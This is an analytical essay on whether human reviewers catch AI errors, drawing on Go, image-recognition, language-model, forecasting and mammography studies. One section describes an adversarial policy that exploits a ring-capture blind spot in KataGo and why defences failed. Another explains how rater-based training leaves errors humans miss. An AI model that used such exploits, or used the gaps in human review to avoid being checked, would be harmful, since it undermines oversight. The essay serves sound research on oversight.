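Random human lapses are unrelated to the AI's errors, so they lower the correlation between human and AI errors without making the person a better backup. In the earlier example, the AI errs on 5% of cases and the person on 10%, with φ at 0.4, and the person is right on 38% of the AI's errors. Suppose the person grows tired and gets wrong, at random, a tenth of the cases they would otherwise have got right. φ falls to 0.28, but the person is now right on only 34% of the AI's errors. A low correlation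 is valuable only if it comes from the person knowing or seeing something that the AI does not.

A model's typical weakness is brittleness, meaning it can excel on familiar kinds of input but fail completely on an unfamiliar kind. One example comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. Go programs have been far stronger than the best humans for years. KataGo, the strongest freely available program when researchers attacked it, learned mainly by playing against itself.

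Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to exploit weaknesses in KataGo. The opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical game, and often dropped only one move before it lost the ring. Yet the opponent is so weak in general that human amateurs beat it. When KataGo searched much further ahead, through ten million positions per move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

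A second Go program would have been a poor check on the first. KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, reported testing other programs around 2020 or 2021 and finding the same weakness in all of them. Human players have since used the trick to defeat several leading programs. Yet an amateur who could hardly win a normal game against these programs can see that the ring is in danger.

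The weakness has also proved hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. The resulting program beat the original opponent, but a retrained one won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched deeply.
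- Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an opponent against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo resisted the earlier attacks but still lost 42% of games to the last opponent at the same search depth.
- They built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes images differently from the type KataGo uses. It lost 78% of games to an adapted opponent.

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. Human players find these variations similar and about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to handle one could still lose to another. Since changing the type of network did not remove the problem, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. In self-play, the opponent has the same blind spot as the program, so the program is unlikely to discover it.

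The defences did make attacks harder, and these positions seldom arise unless someone creates them deliberately. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years without anyone exploiting the flaw, as far as Wang and colleagues knew. The flaw would barely affect a correlation between human and KataGo errors measured on ordinary games. In most other disagreements with KataGo, the amateur would be wrong, so a human check helps here only if the person knows which kind of position to look for.

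### Why they fail together

People and AI systems both fail on some cases because the evidence is missing, as with tumours that do not show on a mammogram. In the house price experiment, the prices were sellers' asking prices, and neither a table of data nor a photograph shows that a seller is unusually optimistic.

Researchers can alter an image so subtly that people notice nothing wrong but a neural network misclassifies it. Veerabadran and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2023 that such alterations influence human perception too. The effect on people is slight, but it suggests that networks and people are partly sensitive to the same patterns.

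Other shared errors arise because the AI learned from people. If hospitals train a program on radiologists' opinions, it learns to treat the cancers they overlooked as healthy tissue. Training it on biopsies and later diagnoses instead gives it a chance to learn what the radiologists missed. Similarly, a doctor and a language model that both learned an outdated treatment from the same textbooks will make the same mistake.

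Language models can also pick up popular misconceptions from the text they learn from. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The larger models they tested were generally less truthful than the smaller ones, apparently because they had learned to imitate human writing better. Later models can stop making errors like these, however. In 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues found that earlier language models tended to give the same intuitive wrong answers as people to certain trick questions, while newer chat models mostly answered them correctly. Mistakes that experts have not yet noticed themselves are the most likely to persist.

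Human ratings may create a further kind of overlap. Developers often train language models to produce answers that human raters prefer. If the raters do not notice an error, the model receives the same reward as for a correct answer. Training therefore mainly reduces the errors that people can see, and a growing share of the model's remaining mistakes are ones a human checker would miss. This can happen even if no human would have made those mistakes unaided.

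Learning from human answers can also make an AI system's errors less like people's. This happened with the second picture-recognition network in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment. It learned from both human answers and the correct labels, so training could use the differences between them to identify where people tend to go wrong. When human judgement is the only standard available, training cannot separate people's mistakes from their correct answers.

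### Where to expect overlap

People and AI systems should fail on many of the same cases when the AI learned the task from human judgements and the person checking it sees only what the AI sees. This would apply to essay marking if the model learned from teachers' marks and the checker has only the essay. They should share fewer failures when the AI learned from outcomes or from its own play, and fewest when the person also has separate evidence, as a doctor does after examining the patient.

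Experts can lose an advantage that comes from seeing evidence the AI lacks. Hemmer and colleagues chose to withhold the photographs from their model, but a developer could have included them. As hospitals and companies give AI systems more of their records, images and conversations, their experts will less often know something that the AI does not.

Rastogi and colleagues criticise studies that give people only the information the model has, or that use untrained volunteers for work requiring expertise. A study that shows a doctor only the scan may find more overlap between the doctor's mistakes and the model's than there would be in a clinic, where the doctor can also talk to the patient.

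## How much do human and AI errors overlap when measured?

Some of the earliest large records of human and AI errors on the same cases come from image recognition, where many people and programs can label the same pictures.

### People and image-recognition networks

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called *error consistency* (κ, kappa). It starts from the share of cases on which two judges are either both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected from independent judges with the same error rates p and q, and then rescales the result:

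κ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

expected share = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A κ of 0 means that the two judges' errors coincide no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases. When both judges have the same error rate, κ equals φ; otherwise it is somewhat closer to zero.

In the experiments, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Sixteen standard neural networks labelled the same pictures. In one set, each picture combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. For these pictures, κ averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. Other pairs of networks with quite different designs also made much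 the same errors.

The 0.07 figure is a poor guide to ordinary work. Earlier research had shown that networks like these rely heavily on texture, while people rely on shape, so these pictures were almost certain to make their errors differ.

Steyvers and colleagues used less contrived material. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise each, then had 145 people and five networks label the resulting 4,800 pictures, with at least six people per picture. On some pictures, at least four networks were right but at most one person was, while on others all six people were confidently right but at most one network was.

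At the lowest noise level, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These are estimated correlations between the judges' confidence in each possible label, not values of φ. Two judges can have similar confidence in the wrong labels and still both choose the right one. But the ranking partly agrees with that of Geirhos and colleagues, since a person and a network again had less in common than two people or two networks. A network could therefore be better than a second person at catching a person's errors.

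In 2021, Geirhos and a larger group tested newer networks, some trained on up to a billion images. In many cases, models trained on ten to a thousand times as many images made errors more like people's. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) later recalculated the results with margins of error. Two people's errors still overlapped more than a person's and a model's, but the margins for individual models overlapped, so it remains unclear which models err most like people.

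### Paid raters and language models

For language models, Shi and colleagues have assembled what they describe as the largest known set of safety-related tasks for such comparisons, with 3,957 questions from eight datasets. For example, raters judge whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. The researchers hired 416 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and collected 35,613 judgements. A third of these came from people working without AI help. (Raters who did have AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors.)

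Three unaided people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The AI's answer was likewise the most common of five attempts. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the AI, the results were:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The human committees were right on 62.5% of questions and the AI on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent, so the committees were right on only 37% of the questions the AI got wrong.

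A second AI's errors would have overlapped more with Sonnet's than the human committees' errors did. On the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues reserved for testing, φ was 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 0.41 between people and models, as noted earlier. The committees and Gemini were almost equally accurate on those questions (64.6% and 64.9%), so as backups for Sonnet they differed mainly in which questions they got wrong. The published accuracies imply that people were right on 37% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, and Gemini on 24%.

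Part of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and both the people and the AI give the correct answer, the question counts as a joint failure. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's reference answers to be right, and they mention some debatable ones, such as that a robot should refuse an instruction to slice a potato. If 10% of the answers were wrong, everyone was marked wrong on those questions, and errors on the rest were independent, joint failures would be about 17.5%. Even in this extreme case, a faulty key would explain only about half of the gap between 13% and 22%. It would also inflate the overlap between the two models.

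On factual questions, the committees were right 80% of the time, compared with 71% for single raters, because voting cancels out many random errors. One person kept as a backup is therefore likely to catch fewer errors than a committee would.

### The choice of tasks

Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty datasets and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. For example, they dropped a test of finding hidden backdoors in software because the model scored 96%. This made sense for their purpose, since people have little to correct when an AI is almost always right. But they set no similar limit on human accuracy, so the selection may favour tasks on which people can help.

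It also makes φ hard to apply to other work, because φ depends on the mix of cases. People's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong is safer to apply, but only if an AI that rarely errs makes the same kinds of error as one that gets a third of questions wrong.

The published accuracies can be used to work out the overlap on each dataset. The table shows the six with more than 200 test questions, again with Sonnet as the AI:

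| Task | AI wrong | People wrong | Both wrong | φ | Share of the AI's errors people got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot do this? | 22% | 15% | 12% | 0.57 | 46% |
| Is this true of a given culture? | 27% | 29% | 16% | 0.42 | 40% |
| Is this AI message deceptive? | 53% | 53% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 51% | 60% | 39% | 0.37 | 22% |
| Factual questions | 19% | 20% | 9% | 0.33 | 53% |
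| Which of two replies did a user prefer? | 47% | 54% | 30% | 0.18 | 36% |

The average over all eight datasets, weighted by size, is about 0.38, so the overall figure of 0.41 is not mainly a result of pooling easy datasets with hard ones. However, each dataset still contains its own mix of easy and hard items.

People can be a useful backup even when φ is high. The robot questions have the highest φ in the table, yet people were right on nearly half of Sonnet's errors there, because they made fewer errors themselves. On the questions about users' preferences, φ was much lower, but people were right on a smaller share of Sonnet's errors. Raters saw those replies without the earlier conversation, so many of their errors may have been close to guesses, which don't tend to match anyone else's errors.

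People and AI differed partly in how cautious they were. On robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. With messages about insider trading, Sonnet was more likely to call a message deceptive. It wrongly flagged 31 honest messages that people cleared, but it also caught four deceptive ones that people missed.

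An organisation might get that sort of difference without hiring anybody, by telling a second copy of the AI to be more or less cautious. People add something beyond this only if they can tell which of the tasks the AI accepts are dangerous. They seem to have managed this to some extent, since they corrected many more of Sonnet's decisions on these robot tasks than they spoiled.

### Forecasts

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder compared human and AI predictions on two sets of questions. The first was 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench, for which they used expert forecasts. The second was 43 survey experiments in social science, where people and models predicted the size of each effect. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, with GPT-5 as the AI, and 0.216 on the experiments, with the smaller GPT-5-mini.

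The near-total overlap in the first figure doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasters made the same mistakes. Unlike wrong answers, forecasting errors include uncertainty about the events themselves, which no forecaster could have removed and which counts as shared error. Suppose two forecasters each give a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, and 70 of the events happen. Neither has made a mistake, but each forecast is 30 points too low when the event happens and 70 points too high when it does not, so the two sets of errors have a correlation of 1.

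The ForecastBench figures are also odd. Answering 50% to every question would give a mean squared error of 0.25, but the experts' error was 0.514 and GPT-5's was 0.451. When Byun and Wilder told GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, its error fell to 0.216. This improvement suggests a problem with the set of questions or with how the researchers matched forecasts to outcomes, so the 0.963 is weak evidence that experts and AI share blind spots.

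The experiments are a better test because the outcome to predict is a measured effect rather than a yes or no. But there are only 43 experiments, and if each counts as one observation, a correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.5.

Byun and Wilder also tried a range of prompts to make the models err differently from people. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation. On ForecastBench, asking GPT-5 to estimate the human error and correct for it raised the correlation to 0.995, and showing it a person's reasoning and asking for a different line of thought raised it to 0.985.

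The exception was the prompt for an unreasonable forecast, this time given to GPT-5-mini for the social science experiments. The correlation fell to −0.338, but the model's mean squared error rose by about a quarter. Combining its forecasts with the human ones reduced the error of the best human-only prediction by about 6%, a small improvement on the nearly 3% reduction with the ordinary prompt.

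The relation between human and AI forecasts also changed with the subject. Byun and Wilder used all but one topic to fit a formula for combining the two, then applied it to the topic left out. For experiments on setting the political agenda, it did as well as a formula fitted to that topic, but for experiments on attitudes to immigration, its error was about six times as large. An organisation that measures how its experts' and AI's errors overlap on one kind of question may therefore learn little about the overlap on another.

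### Doctors, scientists and radiologists

Organisations that want a human backup would mostly keep experts, whose errors may differ from those of paid online raters. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Zöller and colleagues compared physicians with five language models, including GPT-4. They used 2,133 written descriptions of medical cases, for which physicians had made 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than physicians or models alone, whether singly or in groups. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of error. When the models missed the right diagnosis, physicians often listed it.

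That is good evidence that doctors know things that these models did not. It does not show how small the overlap is, because even a partner whose errors correlate strongly with the group's can improve it. The doctors saw only the text that the models saw, so the overlap would probably be smaller in a clinic. But the models date from around 2024, and current ones are much better at diagnosis.

Luo and colleagues, writing in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, measured the overlap between neuroscientists and language models more directly. They showed experts and models two versions of a research abstract, one with altered results, and asked which was the original. The models were right about 81% of the time and the experts about 63%. How difficult the experts found each case correlated at only about 0.15 with how difficult a model found it, compared with about 0.75 between two models. However,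 only a handful of experts judged each case, so the estimates of how difficult experts found it are rough. This lowers the measured correlation, so the true overlap is probably greater than 0.15 suggests.

Of the expert studies here, the Seoul mammography study shows the most overlap, with a φ of 0.54 among women who had cancer. But that figure covers only missed cancers. The radiologists caught 21% of the cancers the AI missed and correctly cleared 89% of its false alarms.

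The 89% is less impressive than it looks because a radiologist who called nobody back would have scored 100%. Similarly, a radiologist who called everybody back would have found every cancer the AI missed. Any single figure for overlap depends on how readily the radiologists and the AI raise an alarm, and on how many healthy people are in the sample. Almost everyone screened is healthy, so a measure that counts all errors equally would mostly reflect false alarms and be little affected by missed cancers.

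### How alike are two AI systems?

Luo and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and the study of fake legal evidence all found less overlap in errors between a person and an AI than between two AI systems, but each compared only a few models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349.

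Kim and colleagues measured something narrower than φ does: how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On the first leaderboard, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. These figures don't measure how often two models fail on the same question. They matter because comparing two models' answers doesn't reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer, whereas different answers at least show that somebody should check.

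Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, matched more often. But models from different companies aren't necessarily different. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The vote fell short of that partly because the models that were wrong tended to agree, and partly because it included weaker models.

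These results support the claim that humans share fewer errors with an AI than a second AI does, which the argument for human backups needs, but they do not establish it for every pair. A carefully chosen second AI, trained on different data or given different information, might share fewer errors with the first than the average leaderboard model does.

### Does overlap grow as models improve?

Errors seem to overlap more between AI systems that are more accurate. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues estimate that this figure rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. They found the same tendency in two other datasets, including one in which models rated job applicants, and they note that Goel and colleagues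 reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with another measure.

Faulty answer keys could exaggerate this trend. The questions on that leaderboard come from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. When the key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the correct answer and be marked wrong, which counts as a shared mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors. The job ratings are subjective, so they do not settle the matter either.

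There is less evidence for people and AI. Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate networks erred more like people on silhouettes, but less like people on ordinary photographs. Accuracy made no difference on line drawings or on the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. AlexNet, from 2012, was about as consistent with people as the newest networks they tested. The increase in consistency found in 2021 came with much larger training sets, so it may be due more to the training data than to accuracy.

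Nobody seems to have tested successive language models over several years on questions that the same people answered. The data from Shi and colleagues allow a small comparison between models, because they also tested Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, against the same human committees. On the six datasets where the AI did not search the web, Qwen was right on 53% of questions and Sonnet on 61%. The published accuracies imply a φ between model and human errors of 0.42 for Qwen and 0.39 for Sonnet. People correctly answered 36% of the questions Qwen got wrong and 34% of those Sonnet got wrong.

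The stronger model's errors overlapped with people's about as much as the weaker model's did. Two models are too few to show a trend, and both are well behind the best models of late 2026. Even if people were still right on about a third of the AI's errors as models improved, they would have fewer errors to correct. If an AI erred on 1% of cases, a human committee would be right where the AI was wrong in about one case in 300, and someone would still have to recognise which case that was.

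## When a person and an AI disagree, can anyone tell which is right?

When a person and an AI make different mistakes, the difference helps only if someone settles their disagreements correctly. This becomes harder as the AI improves. Suppose an AI gets 1% of yes-or-no questions wrong, a person gets 10% wrong, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 cases, we would expect:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
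|---|---|---|
| Person right | 8,910 | 90 |
| Person wrong | 990 | 10 |

The person and the AI disagree on 1,080 cases, or 10.8%, and the AI is wrong in only 90 of those, about 8%. Always siding with the person would correct 90 errors and introduce 990 new ones. Someone who knew only the two error rates would do best to side with the AI every time, so the person's answer would never change the result.

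Even when the AI is much more accurate than the person, and the person is usually wrong when they disagree, the disagreement is a useful warning. If there is a reliable way to find the truth, such as a biopsy, investigating all 1,080 disagreements would expose 90 of the AI's 100 errors. Investigating 1,080 cases chosen at random would expose about 11. Finding each error through disagreements takes an average of 12 investigations, plus the person's time on all 10,000 cases. That effort may be worthwhile when an error could kill someone, but not when it would only annoy a customer.

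The investigation also has to be very accurate. If it gives the right answer in 95% of disagreements, 64 errors remain, compared with 100 for the AI alone. If it is right in only 90%, 118 errors remain, which is worse than relying on the AI alone. A second expert who is no better than the first is not good enough, unless they have more time or better evidence.

The check is less efficient when the person and the AI make some of the same errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people were right on roughly a third of the AI's errors. If that were true here, the person and the AI would disagree on about 970 cases, and the AI would be wrong in only one in 29 of those. A second AI that also errs on 1% of cases, with an error correlation (φ) of 0.6, would disagree with the first on 79 cases, and the first would be wrong in 40 of them. On these assumptions, the second AI would expose more errors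 than the person, with about a twelfth as many investigations. The person would be worth adding only to catch errors that the two AI systems share.

### Can a rule choose between them?

Few organisations can investigate every disagreement, so most need a way to choose between the two answers. It seems obvious to choose the one given with more confidence, for example a doctor's answer at 90% over an AI's at 60%.

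Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no rule for deciding case by case whether to trust the person or the AI is safe in general. They assume that both give a probability for every case and that both are *calibrated*, meaning that when one of them gives a 70% chance, the answer is yes 70% of the time. A rule turns the two probabilities into a single yes or no, for example by averaging them or by following whoever is more confident. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the worse of the two in every situation. They show that a reliable rule must always follow the same partner, except when the other partner is completely certain.

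In a hypothetical example, a doctor and an AI assess 200 patients, and each gives every patient either a 90% or a 40% chance of having a disease.

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Each gives 100 patients a 90% chance of having the disease, and 90 of them have it. Each gives the other 100 a 40% chance, and 40 of them have it. If each diagnoses the disease whenever the chance is above 50%, each makes 50 mistakes. Following whichever is more confident leads to 60 mistakes, because it gives the wrong answer in all 20 disagreements. Averaging the two probabilities has the same result. The doctor's 90% is correct on average for all the patients who receive it, but too high for those to whom the AI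 gives 40%.

Records of past disagreements would solve the problem in this example. They would show that the answer had always been no, and following that pattern would reduce the mistakes to 40. Peng and colleagues survey successful methods of combining predictions and find that the methods rely either on this kind of joint record or on independent errors. Since nobody can ensure that a person's errors are independent of an AI's, they recommend collecting the records.

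The exception for complete certainty is useful where one partner can spot obvious mistakes. Peng and colleagues give the example of sports in which a machine makes the calls it is certain about, such as whether a tennis ball was out. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a similar scheme, in which an AI decides alone on the mammograms it is confident about and two radiologists read the rest. But the AI is only confident, not certain, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover this scheme.

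The theorem is about what a rule can guarantee in every situation, so a rule that fails in some situations may still work well in most real ones. It also covers only rules based on the two probabilities, whereas a senior doctor who examines the patient again has more information.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, allow the choice to depend on anything about the case. They ask when the final decisions will be more accurate than both the person's and the AI's. Suppose that whoever makes the final decision never departs from an answer on which the person and the AI agree. The final decisions are then better than both if, and only if, two conditions hold:

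- When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more than half the time.
- When it sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more than half the time.

The final decisions differ from the AI's only where they follow the person's answer, so they are more accurate than the AI's if they are right more often than wrong in those cases. Likewise, they are more accurate than the person's if they are right more often than wrong where they follow the AI instead. An organisation should therefore count how often the final decision is right in each group of cases. In the example with error rates of 1% and 10%, the AI is right in 92% of disagreements, so a person has to choose very carefully when to overrule it.

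Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the counts they published.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Clinicians kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Clinicians gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right |
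|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures on spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Small bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |

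In the first three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI alone would have done better. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which people may stop correcting an AI that is much stronger than they are.

The counts suggest a different explanation for the four unsuccessful studies, which is that clinicians kept their wrong answers as well as their right ones. Clinicians who had been right kept their answer against a wrong AI between 85% and 91% of the time, more often than in two of the three successful studies. With the knee scans, clinicians who disagreed with the AI kept their answer 91% of the time when they were right and 84% of the time when they were wrong, so they could hardly tell the two situations apart. With the spinal X-rays, the figures were 90% and 19%.

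Clinicians were also good at telling when to change their minds about colorectal lesions. These two studies used real AI tools. The other five used simulated ones, which may have made the AI's mistakes harder to recognise, but two studies are too few to be sure. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians were not much better at judging when to trust the AI than in the unsuccessful studies. They still gained slightly, partly because they were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

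The counts also show how often the clinicians' first answers, given before they saw the AI's, were wrong when the AI was wrong too. Campagner and colleagues don't report the following figures, which are calculated from those counts. For colorectal lesions, φ is about 0.36, and the clinicians were right 52% of the time when the AI was wrong. For spinal X-rays, φ is about 0.01, and they were right 78% of the time. The X-ray study covers only 288 decisions. The clinician and the AI were both wrong on 14 of them, about as many as chance alone would produce, but with so few decisions the true overlap could well be somewhat larger.

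Accuracy would have been 95% on the X-rays and 87% on the colorectal lesions if someone had always picked the right answer when either the clinician or the AI had it. The clinicians achieved a little over half of that possible improvement on the X-rays and about a third on the lesions. Even in the most successful studies, clinicians lost much of the benefit of making different mistakes from the AI when they chose between the two answers.

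### Experiments since 2020

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest survey of such experiments. It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. They fell short of the better partner by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23), a small effect by the usual conventions.

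The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination was better than both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination was worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. People were right 81% of the time when recognising birds and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. People were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

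Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. The seven clinical studies fit this pattern, since combining clinicians with an AI succeeded only where the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI. This is a problem for human backups, because an organisation that relies on an AI has often chosen it because it is more accurate than its staff.

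In more than 95% of the systems surveyed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The survey therefore mainly tests how well people judge disagreements they are part of, and it provides little evidence about other arrangements, such as having a third person settle disputes. The AI systems also date from 2023 or earlier. Telling people how confident the AI was or explaining its answer made no significant difference on average.

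Later results are mixed. In the 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues described earlier, diagnoses combined from physicians and language models were more accurate than either alone. In that study, nobody had to decide personally whether to trust the AI. But combining answers by rule does not always help either, as Shi and colleagues found with their safety-related questions. A perfect rule for choosing between the human committee's answer and Claude Sonnet 4.6's would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. They tried several kinds of rule:

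- Choose whichever answer comes with more confidence, after adjusting the confidence scores to match past accuracy.
- Choose the human answer whenever the AI's confidence falls below a certain level.
- Predict from both confidence scores how likely each answer is to be right, and choose the likelier one.

They tested these rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, including some in which people had seen AI assistance. Even when they picked, for each combination, the rule that did best on the test questions, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human and the AI. Some combinations gained, but most gains were far smaller than a perfect rule would have achieved.

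The main difficulty was that confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Shi and colleagues measured the human committees' confidence by how much the three raters agreed, and agreement was higher for the right answer only 64% of the time. Adjusting the scores improved their calibration but did not consistently make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A rule based on the content of the question found more of the cases where people were right and the AI was wrong, but it also overruled the AI more often when the AI was right.

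Shi and colleagues fitted these rules to records of past human and AI answers, which Peng and colleagues consider necessary for a guarantee. The records were evidently not enough here, but they covered only about 800 questions, spread over six quite different tasks. A hospital with years of recorded disagreements about one kind of scan might do better.

### Two readers and an arbiter

Breast screening programmes settle similar disagreements every day. In much of Europe, two trained readers examine each mammogram. If only one sees something suspicious, the case goes to arbitration or a consensus discussion, where usually two readers decide together whether to recall the woman. Some centres also discuss cases that both readers flagged. Recalled women have further imaging and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy. According to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent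 reader for double reading* (2023), two readers with arbitration find 6–15% more cancers while keeping recalls low.

Arbitration determines which suspicions are worth investigating, and the biopsy then shows whether there is cancer. For women who are not recalled, the answer comes only later, if a cancer causes symptoms before the next screening (an *interval cancer*) or shows up at that screening.

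ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, added an AI to this system as a third reader. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) report results for 55,581 women screened in 2021 and 2022 in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and the AI read each mammogram without knowing one another's conclusions. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the case and could see the AI's score and markings. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what different combinations of readers would have found.

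| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled after discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI led to 21% more women being flagged, which suggests that the AI and the radiologists marked different things as suspicious. The discussion then removed so many false alarms that recalls fell by 4%, while cancers found rose by 4%.

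The table also shows that the radiologists, as a backup for the AI, found 23 cancers it had not flagged, but this took 855 additional recalls, or 37 for each extra cancer. Adding the AI to the two radiologists found 19 more cancers with 87 additional recalls, fewer than five for each. Whether it is worth recalling 37 women to find one more cancer depends on how the harm of missed cancers is weighed against the harm of unnecessary tests, and different countries may weigh them differently.

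The trial could count only cancers found in women who were recalled, so its figures can't show how many cancers all three readers missed or how many were wrongly dismissed during the discussion.

### Which cancers each reader misses

*Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) describes a Dutch study of 42,236 examinations that followed women for longer. A single radiologist found 46.9% of the cancers, an AI 48.6%, the two together 60.2%, and two radiologists 51.7%. If "together" means that either of them flagged the cancer, only the AI found about 13% of the cancers, only the radiologist found about 12%, and both missed 40%. φ for missed cancers would then be about 0.50, close to the 0.54 in the Seoul study. The combination raised false alarms for 4.2% of women without cancer, compared with 2.3% for two radiologists.

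Some cancers that people miss are easy to see afterwards. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, 14 radiologists looked again at the 26 disputed cancers. They judged cancer very likely in 33% of their readings of the cancers that people had missed and 20% of their readings of those the AI had missed. With so few cancers, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, some of the human misses were lapses, and an arbiter who looked again would have a fair chance of correcting them.

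The number of cancers an AI misses also depends on the risk score at which it flags an examination. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* compared an AI's risk scores with the results of Norwegian screening. The AI would have missed 18.5% of the cancers found at screening if it had flagged only the 3% of examinations with the highest scores, but 1.8% if it had flagged the highest 30%. A hospital can therefore reduce the number of cancers that only its radiologists would catch by lowering this threshold, although it will then have more flagged examinations to sort through.

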